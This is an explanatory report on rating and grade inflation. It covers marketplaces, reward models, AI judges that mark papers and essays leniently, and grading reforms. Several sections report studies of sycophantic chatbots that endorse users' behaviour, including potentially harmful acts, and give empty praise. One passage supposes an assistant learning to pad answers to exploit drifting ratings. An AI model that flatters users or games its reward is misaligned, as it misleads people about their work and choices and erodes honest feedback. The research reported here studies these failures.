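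A five-star rating used to be a strong recommendation but now gives clients almost no information. A lower rating is a worse sign than it used to be and more informative, but only 11% of jobs now receive one, so on average a rating carries about a third of the information it once did.

Clients can make up for this by reading more ratings. A client who knew how often each type of worker gets 5 stars would need eight early ratings per worker, or 26 later ones, to classify workers correctly at least 95% of the time. Inflation would therefore matter little for a worker with hundreds of jobs, but a great deal for one with three.

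### Mixed dates, raters and scales

If half of the ratings come from each period, good workers have 5 stars on 79% of their ratings and poor workers on 45%. Each rating then carries 0.09 bits of information if the site does not show dates, compared with an average of 0.14 bits if it does. Hiding the dates therefore loses about a third of the information.

The same arithmetic applies if all the ratings come from one year but half of the raters are strict and half are generous. A client who knew which raters were strict would get 0.14 bits per rating, and one who did not would get 0.09.

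In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, a worker's profile shows a lifetime average, weighted by the value of each job, and a more prominent average for the last six months. The lifetime average mixes ratings given under different standards in different years. A typical worker from early 2007 would score more than a star lower than a typical worker from 2016, partly because standards fell between those years.

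Pooling marks from AI judges can also mix standards, because their marks depend on the scale they use. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales, then converted every score to a range from 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points, still moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the range. So a developer who pools marks from a 1-to-5 scale with marks from a 0-to-10 scale can't rely on simple arithmetic to make them comparable.

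### What top-heavy ratings still reveal

Hui and colleagues found that about 98.6% of eBay ratings were positive, yet they estimated that buyers could still use ratings to identify whether a seller was high-quality with over 95% accuracy after 25 sales. They assumed that 69% of new sellers were high-quality, the average guess in a survey of 1,000 online shoppers, so a buyer who trusted every new seller would already be right 69% of the time.

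Much of the information comes from buyers who say nothing. The shoppers put the chance of a good experience at 88% with a high-quality seller and 49% with a "not-so-good" one. In the fitted model, buyers rate about 74% of good experiences and 7% of bad ones, and slightly more when a purchase changes their view of the seller. Leaving out that small extra gives these figures:

| | High-quality seller | Weaker seller |
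|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings as a share of all ratings | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| Positive ratings as a share of all sales | 65% | 36% |

Buyers can tell the two sellers apart much more easily if they can also see which sales went unrated. By the same calculation as before, one rating gives about 0.025 bits of information about the seller's type, while one sale, rated or unrated, gives about 0.054 bits.

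The 95% estimate assumes that buyers can see this and know how to interpret it. It also assumes that everyone who leaves a rating is honest, so the only bias comes from people who don't leave one. That is a milder problem than inflation in the labour market, where some employers gave at least four stars to people they would definitely not hire again. The estimate shows that ratings can be nearly all positive and still useful, but not that they remain as useful when raters give dishonest praise.

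In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used eBay data to test whether buyers' silence is informative about sellers. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, rated or not. This measure predicted buyers' later experiences better than eBay's published percentage of positive ratings, which left out unrated sales. When eBay's search results gave more prominence to sellers who did well on the new measure, shoppers were more likely to come back to the site.

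### What compressed ratings do to a reward model

A reward model trained on absolute ratings learns to predict the average rating for each kind of answer. Suppose annotators give AI answers only 4s and 5s, and give 5s at the same rates as in the example of the workers. Before inflation, good answers average 4.60 and poor ones 4.10. After inflation, they average 4.98 and 4.80, so the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.18.

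The smaller gap weakens the next stage of training. In the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues use, training multiplies the odds of a good answer over a poor one by e^(*β* × gap). If *β* is 5, the old gap multiplies the odds by about 12 and the new one by about 2.5. The developer could multiply all the scores by 2.8 to restore the gap, but this would multiply the errors too. Measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision would take about four times as many ratings.

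A reward model can learn something false from ratings made to different standards. Suppose annotators become a point more generous halfway through a project, just as the answers they are rating become longer. If the reward model is trained without the dates of the ratings, it may learn to score long answers a point higher, and the assistant may then learn to pad its answers.

Comparisons avoid that problem when one annotator judges both answers by the same standard, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. But they cannot help when the answers are equally good. If annotators pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, each choice provides 0.19 bits of information about which is better, but at 55% it provides only 0.007 bits. Answers apparently became harder to tell apart while Meta was developing Llama 2, and when that happens, developers need far more comparisons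 to learn the same amount.

A tie between two ratings may hide a difference that annotators could see. Suppose a developer uses the invented ratings to compare good AI answers with poor ones in pairs. Inflation raises the share of tied pairs from 42% to 79%. When the ratings differ, the good answer has the higher one about 93% of the time, both before and after inflation. Inflated ratings would therefore give the developer fewer usable comparisons, but those comparisons would still be reliable. Asking annotators directly which answer they prefer could recover some of the hidden differences, since annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference often preferred one of two answers that they had scored equally.

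Comparing two ratings from the same person also removes differences in how harshly people rate. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers turned 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas into pairs from the same scientist, then tested whether reward models and AI judges preferred the same idea as the scientist. AI judges that scored each idea did especially badly because they gave nearly every idea the same middling score.

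### How AI marks for human work compare with experts' marks

Researchers can compare an assistant's marks for essays or papers with those of experts. The assistant may be too generous on average, give marks that are too close together, or put the work in the wrong order. Each fault can occur without the others, so researchers need to check the average, the spread and the correlation separately.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, 2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked for students' degrees. The table gives some of their results. Rank correlation is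 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Work and AI marker | Average: experts | Average: AI | Standard deviation: experts | Standard deviation: AI | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR papers, GPT-5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| ICLR papers, Qwen3-VL | 4.3 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| ICLR papers, Llama 4 Scout | 4.3 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | −0.02 |
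| Cambridge assignments, Gemini 3 Flash | 67.7 | 66.6 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| Nottingham assignments, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9 | 59.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 0.46 |

GPT-5 was 2.5 points too generous but still ranked the papers fairly well, whereas Qwen and Llama were more generous and hardly ranked them at all. If marks follow bell curves, the information in an AI mark about the expert's mark is

information = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²)

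where *r* is the ordinary correlation between them. For GPT-5 *r* was 0.62, which gives 0.35 bits. For Qwen it was 0.13, which gives about 0.01. The formula contains neither the average nor the spread, so a generous marker can be informative and a strict one useless. For the same reason, a high correlation cannot show that a marker is fair. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore measured absolute agreement, which drops when one marker is consistently more generous.

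GPT-5's marks were also less compressed than they look in the table, because the experts' standard deviation of 1.9 includes disagreement between reviewers of the same paper. The figures for accepted and rejected papers imply that the papers' average expert scores had a standard deviation of about 1.25, not far above GPT-5's 1.0.

Newer models were not always generous. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), three models reviewed 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics. The conference had accepted a hundred of the papers as talks, its most selective category, and another hundred as posters, and it had rejected the rest. These are the median scores:

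| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini scored rejected papers about two points too high, but all three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None of them distinguished talks from posters, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude were no more generous than the human reviewers with rejected papers. Correcting for leniency would therefore not have helped identify the very best papers.

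GPT-5.4 looks much less generous here than GPT-5 did in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, but this is poor evidence that leniency has fallen, because the two teams gave their models different instructions. Instructions alone can move the average score by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* by having DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 papers from ICLR 2024 under ten sets of instructions.

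With only the paper and the review form, DeepSeek scored papers 1.46 points above the human average. The excess fell to 0.20 when the instructions stressed how selective the conference was and told the model to choose the lower score when undecided. Its ranking of the papers hardly changed, with the correlation going from 0.377 to 0.387. Another version added the conference's past scores and told the model to lower its first rating, usually by about a point. This cut the excess to 0.05, the closest match to the human average among the ten versions, but its ranking was the worst of the ten, with a correlation of 0.321.

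Compression, the bunching of marks into a narrow range, is harder to remove than leniency. The models in the study by Corsi and colleagues marked lower than the staff on average, but when the staff's marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 points. Stretching its marks until they were as spread out as the staff's raised the error to 7.58, because it magnified Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments. Telling the models not to bunch their marks did not make any of them more accurate.

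Some compression is reasonable when a marker has imperfect evidence, as it is for the manager in Golman and Bhatia's model. To keep squared errors small, a marker whose marks correlate 0.58 with the experts' should spread them about 0.58 times as widely. Gemini's marks at Cambridge were 0.46 times as spread out as the staff's, so they were only slightly too close together. Their narrow range was mostly due to Gemini's limited ability to judge the assignments, and stretching the marks would not have added the missing information.

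Corsi and colleagues also found that the models overmarked weak assignments, which staff had placed below 50, by an average of 11.6 points, and undermarked strong ones, at 70 or above, by 11.9. Part of this pattern would appear with human markers too, because when one examiner gives an assignment 45, that mark is often low by chance, and a second examiner would probably give it more. Earlier studies of British psychology degrees found correlations between two human markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. GPT-5.4 reached 0.67 at Cambridge, within that range, but only 0.34 at Manchester Metropolitan University.

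Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably improve on the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may have been the staff's, because if an examiner misjudged an assignment, three accurate models would all appear wrong in the same direction.

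Research ideas seem especially hard for AI models to rate. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), models rated the novelty of 1,381 ideas from 1 to 5. They gave mostly 3s and 4s and rarely identified the least and most novel ideas correctly. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, none of the three AI judges' scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' scores on any quality. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9.

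*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports better results for 50 research proposals written by AI systems. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts, while the experts' correlation with each other was 0.56. This comparison slightly favors the AI judges, because the average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's ratings. A third expert as good as the other two would have had a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

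Results also vary widely for the same kind of task. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), older models' marks for university essays had almost no significant correlation with human marks. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), peer reviews that seemed to be entirely AI-written gave papers of every quality much higher scores than human reviews did. Those scores barely rose from the weakest papers to the strongest, so they gave almost no information about a paper's quality.

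*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only the ranking matters, because a funder can adjust the scores' average and spread afterwards. This is reasonable for a funder that has hundreds of applications to rank and some expert scores to adjust by. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) makes a similar point about research articles. An AI score of 3.05 means almost nothing by itself, but it is useful if you know that it falls in, for example, the top 10% of the model's scores. A student who asks an assistant to mark a single essay has no other scores to compare the mark with, so the mark may be misleading even if the assistant ranks essays well.

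## Do people discount inflated praise?

Inflated praise does little harm if people discount it. An employer who knows that most graduates of a college have A averages will not be very impressed by another, and a user who knows that an assistant calls most drafts excellent can read "excellent" as "fine". Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this is one reason a flattering assistant need not distort decisions. Economic theory shows when such discounting works, but experiments with AI advice and computer praise give less complete evidence on whether people do it.

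### Exaggeration that informed readers can undo

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a speaker who knows how good something is and wants listeners to think it somewhat better. The main example is a financial analyst recommending shares, and another is academics who write glowing letters for their students. Some listeners believe whatever they hear, while others know that the speaker exaggerates and by how much.

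When the speaker cares about the listeners' average opinion, the simplest version of the model gives

message = *x* + *b*/*α*

Here *x* is the true quality, *b* is how far above the truth the speaker wants the average opinion to be, and *α* is the share of listeners who are credulous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student deserves a rating of 60, her teacher wants employers to rate her 65 on average, and a quarter of employers are credulous. The teacher writes a letter that amounts to a rating of 60 + 5/0.25, or 80. Credulous employers believe it, while informed employers subtract 20 and arrive at 60, so the average is 65. The informed employers lose no information, because every letter exaggerates by the same 20 points.

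The teacher exaggerates more when fewer employers are credulous. If only a tenth of them believe the letters, the teacher has to add 50 points to raise employers' average estimate by five, so each remaining believer overestimates the student by 50 points instead of 20. Discounting also penalises honesty, because informed employers who expect 20 points of exaggeration read an honest 60 as a 40.

An assistant usually addresses one user at a time, so it cannot balance a credulous listener against an informed one. Kartik and colleagues also solve the model for a single listener who may or may not be credulous. The speaker follows the same formula for the message but does worse. With the numbers above, an informed listener ends up five points below the 65 the speaker wants, and a credulous one 15 points above it. If the speaker's loss is the square of this gap, the average loss is 0.75 × 25 +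 0.25 × 225, or 75. If listeners could rely on the speaker to be honest, they would all estimate 60 and the loss would be 25. The speaker would therefore gain from a binding commitment to honesty, as the school would in Chan and colleagues' model of grading.

Readers can also fully recover the truth only if the scale has no top. A student who deserves 85 would need a letter worth 105. If letters cannot go above 100, the best students all get the same description, and readers cannot tell them apart by discounting it.

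### When there is nothing to recover

In the model, the letter improves by one point for every point of quality. If the teacher instead wrote a letter worth 80 for everybody, an employer who knew this could stop overrating her students, but couldn't tell from the letters which of them to hire.

Assistants' praise can be nearly the same for good and bad work. In one example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a shallow moral argument "thoughtful and well-reasoned". If a good argument would have received much the same praise, a user who discounts the praise might avoid overconfidence but would still know little about which of two drafts was better.

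Users also can't easily learn how much to discount an assistant's praise. An employer sees many transcripts from the same college and later finds out how its graduates perform, but a user mostly sees an assistant's praise of their own work and seldom learns what an expert would have said about it. Someone who switches to a stricter assistant may keep applying the old discount and take fair praise as lukewarm. According to research that Vennemeyer and colleagues cite, people generally do not think that AI praise has a strategic motive, and many may therefore see no reason to discount it.

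### Flattering advice that moderated choices

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a flattering assistant pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans online and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study so that they could not choose ones that would make flattery look especially harmful or harmless.

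Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone or to chat for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The standard chatbot imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Both used GPT-4o in some chats and GPT-5.2 in others.

Even the standard chatbot was sycophantic. It gave more arguments for people's leanings than against them, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. If participants had taken this at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Instead they moved closer together:

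| | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62.0% | 77.3% |
| Effect on choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap between the two groups | −0.216 | −0.033 |

(Effects are in standard deviations, compared with no chat. "Up" means toward the higher choice, such as giving away more money.)

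Without a chat, the groups differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the standard chatbot closed roughly a fifth of that gap. The more sycophantic version narrowed it only about 15% as much as the standard chatbot did, a change that could easily be chance. With the standard chatbot, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The clearest exception was a question about how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee.

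Three of the tasks offered only two options, which may exaggerate the result. Someone who leans toward "yes" can only stay there or switch to "no", so even random changes of mind look like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about the right option, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations. The groups still moved closer together, whereas 82.3% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push them apart. Only 10.0% had predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one observed.

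The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people useful things they had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, chatting with the standard version reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Across tasks and chatbots, the gap narrowed less when a larger share of the arguments supported the user's leaning. That share was the best predictor of the effect on choices, followed by the chatbot's agreement and then its flattery.

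None of this shows that participants discounted the flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot raised fewer opposing arguments, so even someone who discounted the flattery perfectly would have learned less from it and changed their choice less. Two other findings fit poorly with careful discounting. Participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to the standard chatbot much as everyone else did. The more sycophantic chatbot also raised people's certainty more than the standard one did, even though it seemed to improve their accuracy less.

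Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again (the average was 65%), though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they count against the idea that users always want more flattery. They do not show that users would prefer no flattery, because the standard chatbot was more one-sided than most of the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

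People tended to ask for the chatbot on tasks where they later found it useful, not on those where it reinforced their leanings most. Those who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than those who used it less, so heavy users did not seem especially vulnerable.

### Approval in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much more worrying conclusion, which is the title of their paper: *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, which was 39% for general advice questions.

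The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues had chosen only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the forum's approval rate was zero by design. The models endorsed 47% of the acts on a list of potentially harmful ones, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's action. For the typical model, only 885 of 3,027 replies to advice questions did either. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the other replies in different ways and report that models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

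Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested what approval does to people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. Compared with disapproval, approval had these effects:

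| Effect of approval on | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, with the source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
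| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

(Points on seven-point scales, except for trust, which runs from 0 to 7.)

The effects were smallest in the live chats, where people knew the full story and had their own relationships at stake. Even there, approval made participants more confident that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

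The second experiment comes closest to testing whether people discount AI approval. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI wrote all of the replies. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted the source less and rated its advice lower, but approval changed their view of the conflict about as much as it did for the other group. Their distrust of AI apparently did not lead them to discount its approval.

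With 801 participants, this test could have missed a modest difference between the two groups, and the label "AI" is much less specific than a warning that the adviser sides with nearly everyone. Approval had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, which suggests that people do discount it when they suspect bias. But many may never suspect bias, since Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that participants used terms such as "objective" and "fair" for the approving chatbot about as often as for the disapproving one.

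### How both results can hold

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who consulted an AI with people who decided alone, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. In the live chats, according to the preprint, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first approved about as often as commercial assistants do, but the second was unusually harsh.

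The published percentages imply that participants rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after talking to the approving chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. The experiment cannot show how much of this difference each chatbot caused. The disapproving chatbot caused all of it if participants would have given a rating of 5.2 without any advice, and the approving one did if they would have given 4.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

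The findings about what users like are also compatible if people enjoy some approval but not too much. People preferred an approving chatbot to one that condemned them, and slightly preferred a moderately sycophantic chatbot to a very sycophantic one.

The subject of the advice probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann found no less moderation in moral tasks than in others, but those tasks were decisions such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Few people have as much pride at stake in that choice as in a quarrel with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is involved. The outcomes also differed, because their participants mostly made choices with real money at stake, while Cheng's mainly reported beliefs and intentions.

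Omissions from the advice may matter in both settings. In the economic tasks, the standard chatbot still mentioned enough overlooked points to moderate people's choices. In a personal conflict, the overlooked point is often the other person's side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention it. Someone who knows that an adviser is biased can discount its verdict, but still has to think of the missing argument without help.

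Neither study isolates praise of a user's work. An assistant can tell someone they were right to skip a wedding without praising anything they have made. Cheng and colleagues varied how warm and human-like the replies sounded, but this had no significant effect on participants' judgements of the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann measured flattery, but their participants had written nothing for the chatbot to praise. Their flattery ratings also came from an AI judge, and imprecision in those ratings would weaken the measured link between flattery and choices even if flattery mattered.

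In a study described by Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang (2026) separated agreement from flattery. Agreement alone increased people's trust in an AI but hardly changed their attitudes to self-driving vehicles. People can therefore trust an agreeable assistant more without forming stronger opinions, at least on a subject that few of them take personally.

### Reactions to praise alone

People do discount praise from one another. In a 2002 review, Henderlong and Lepper conclude that praise is more likely to seem like flattery when it does not match what the recipient has done. Experiments suggest that people can fail to discount praise when it comes from a computer.

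In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a shared task. Some received supposedly sincere praise, some received generic feedback, and some received flattery that they knew was unrelated to their performance. Anyone who properly discounted this flattery would have ignored it, because it carried no information. But the people who received it felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer than those who received generic feedback. They responded much like the people who received supposedly sincere praise.

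This experiment is the most direct evidence that knowing praise is empty does not cancel its effect. But it had only about 14 people in each group, so it could have missed a sizeable difference between flattery and sincere praise. It also measured immediate reactions to a simple program. Over a year of daily praise from an assistant, people might learn to ignore the praise, or they might stop believing it but still enjoy it.

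People can also discount praise by considering what it suggests about the speaker's expectations. Warm praise for an easy task can sound insulting because it suggests that the speaker expected little, while criticism after failing a hard task can suggest that the speaker thought the person capable of more. In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (2006), Mishra repeated a 1986 experiment on this effect with computers instead of human evaluators. Mishra later recounted in *AI’s Honey Trap* (2024) that participants took the computer's feedback at face value and preferred praise even for trivial successes. If people respond to AI assistants in the same way, an engineer may be pleased when an assistant congratulates them on a simple sum, even though the same words from a colleague would annoy them.

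Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise*, found that participants who received written criticism from a computer reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, remembered more, and saw the computer as more intelligent. The researchers considered these reactions similar to what research on human conversation would predict, which suggests that people sometimes look beyond the literal meaning of a computer's feedback. Because these results disagree with Mishra's, it is unsafe to assume that people always take such feedback literally or always prefer praise.

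All three experiments predate modern assistants, whose praise can refer to a particular argument or sentence and so may be harder to recognise as empty. But today's users have more experience with computers and may have read about sycophantic chatbots. To test whether they discount praise of their work, researchers could give people identical comments on their own essays, with praise added at random, and ask what mark they expect from an expert. Telling half of them how often the assistant praises weak essays would show whether a specific warning helps. If praise still raised the expected mark after the warning, people would not be discounting it fully, even if they said they didn't trust it.

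## Which changes to rating systems restore information

Because people do not reliably discount inflated ratings and grades, marketplaces and colleges have tried to improve them. A lower average is poor evidence of success, because scores can fall without becoming a better guide to quality.

This happened when Airbnb offered guests the coupons described earlier, which brought in more negative reviews. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) found that the coupons did not change how many nights the properties sold or improve measures of how well the stays went. Fradkin writes in a Platform Papers article of the same title that the paid-for reviews seem to have tracked quality less closely than unprompted ones. The average rating alone might therefore have made the coupons look like a success.

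### Scales with demanding labels

The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied has since tested scales on which the top mark is harder to give. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) describes the trial, which ran for 90 days in the summer of 2018. The platform added an optional question to the private part of its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Others chose from two negative descriptions, one neutral and three positive, so that they could be kind to most freelancers and still save the top label for the best.

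| Version | Top answer | Average answer, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 5 | 4.59 |
| Compared with others hired | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Adjectives | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Compared with expectations | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

Clients gave a 5 on 80.6% of jobs when they rated with numbers, but chose the top label at most 35.8% of the time on the worded scales.

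Garg and Johari's explanation is that people dislike feeling dishonest. A client who gives five stars for mediocre work is hardly lying, because five stars has come to mean "acceptable". But calling the same freelancer the best they have ever hired would be a lie. In the model of reluctance to harm, the new labels increase *b*, the benefit of honesty.

Marks that are more spread out could still be random, so Garg and Johari checked them against later hiring. Clients who gave a freelancer the top label on the "others hired" scale rehired that person 1.56 times as often as average, compared with 1.18 times for a 5 on the number scale. Some difference would be expected because the top label was given less often. But rehiring also declined gradually from one label to the next, whereas clients almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a 5. The labels therefore distinguished among acceptable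 freelancers, while the numbers only separated acceptable freelancers from unacceptable ones.

Rehiring mostly reflects one client's opinion, so Garg and Johari also estimated each freelancer's quality from the ratings of clients who had answered other versions of the question. On the "others hired" scale, freelancers whom those other clients rated highly got clearly higher ratings than middling ones. On the number scale, most freelancers got high ratings whatever their estimated quality. The estimates are noisy because many are based on only about three ratings, but the results agree with the rehiring data.

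Some leniency remained. Clients rated over 80% of freelancers above the average of those they had hired, which is hard to believe unless a few very bad freelancers pulled the average down. In another version, clients read that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, but the average answer hardly changed, at 3.78. Either reluctance to harm freelancers explains little of the remaining leniency, or clients ignored the assurance.

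### Why a trial cannot show that a scale will last

Average marks on the worded scales did not visibly rise during the 90 days, whereas the average on a new star scale rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the three months after the platform introduced it in 2007. This is encouraging, but a trial of this length could miss a slow rise. An increase of 0.01 points a month would add only 0.03 points during the trial but about 1.1 points over nine years, as much as the star ratings gained.

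There was some sign of such a rise. Garg and Johari estimate that clients who submitted at least ten ratings might rate a full point higher after 100 ratings. They expect new clients to keep the overall average down. But in earlier years, star ratings had also risen among clients who were rating a worker for the first time, perhaps because profiles showed them what rating was normal.

The trial also lacked the conditions under which star ratings had inflated. No freelancer or future client saw the answers, so freelancers had no reason to ask for the top label, and clients could not see how often others gave it. On the same platform, private scores started to rise once they counted toward a public score. If "Best Freelancer I've Hired" appeared on profiles, it might also come to mean "acceptable". To find out, a platform would have to display the labels for years and keep checking whether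 they still predicted rehiring.

### Reviews that appear at the same time

Other reforms try to protect honest raters from retaliation. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains that until 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so the second reviewer could punish or reward the first. The company then tested a rule that hid both reviews until host and guest had each written one, or until two weeks after checkout.

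Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, found that the rule led to more reviews, less retaliation and less returning of favours. Ratings fell slightly as a result. But Platform Papers reports that, even with large samples, the researchers detected no effect on market outcomes. The rule removed one reason to be dishonest, but there is no evidence that it helped guests choose better places to stay.

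eBay went further. Garg and Johari, citing work by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, describe how in 2007 it introduced ratings that only buyers could give, and showed them anonymously and only in aggregate. The evidence of a benefit is stronger here than on Airbnb, because disputes fell after eBay also stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. But it comes from comparing the site before and after that change, not from a randomised trial.

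Hiding reviews or making them anonymous makes it safer to give a low mark, but neither reform keeps the meaning of a mark stable. Buyers can still gradually come to treat five stars as the normal mark for adequate service.

### Limits on high grades

Some colleges have restricted high grades directly. Wellesley College decided that from autumn 2004 the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. Professors could justify an exception in writing, and faculty meetings reviewed each department's grades.

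*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared departments that had to lower their grades with departments, mostly in the sciences, that were already below the policy's limit. Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points relative to the others. The share of straight As in the affected departments, which had been about 29%, dropped by 14 percentage points. Grades in the B range became more common, while grades of C-minus or below hardly changed.

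Professors used more of the scale under the rule, although they could have obeyed it by giving everyone a B+, which would have made grades uninformative. Gaps in grades between groups of students also became more similar across departments, which suggests that bunched grades had obscured differences. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would be whether the new grades predicted students' later work better than the old ones had.

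Grades fell more for some groups than for others. In the affected departments, Black students' grades dropped by 0.36 points, and those of students with the lowest verbal test scores dropped by 0.30. Butcher and colleagues point out that this would happen if grade compression had hidden existing gaps, but extra pressure over grades may also have hurt some groups' performance. Relative to other departments, the affected departments lost about 19% of their enrolments in the courses covered and about 30% of their majors. The share of students who would not recommend their professor rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Such penalties make teachers reluctant to grade strictly on their own. From spring 2006, average grades in the affected departments were slightly above the limit again.

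Princeton adopted a different rule in 2004. Each department was to give A-range grades for no more than 35% of course work and 55% of independent work by older students, averaged over time (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment and Grading*). Departments never quite got down to the 35% target. A grades made up 41.8% of course grades in 2010–13, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading*.

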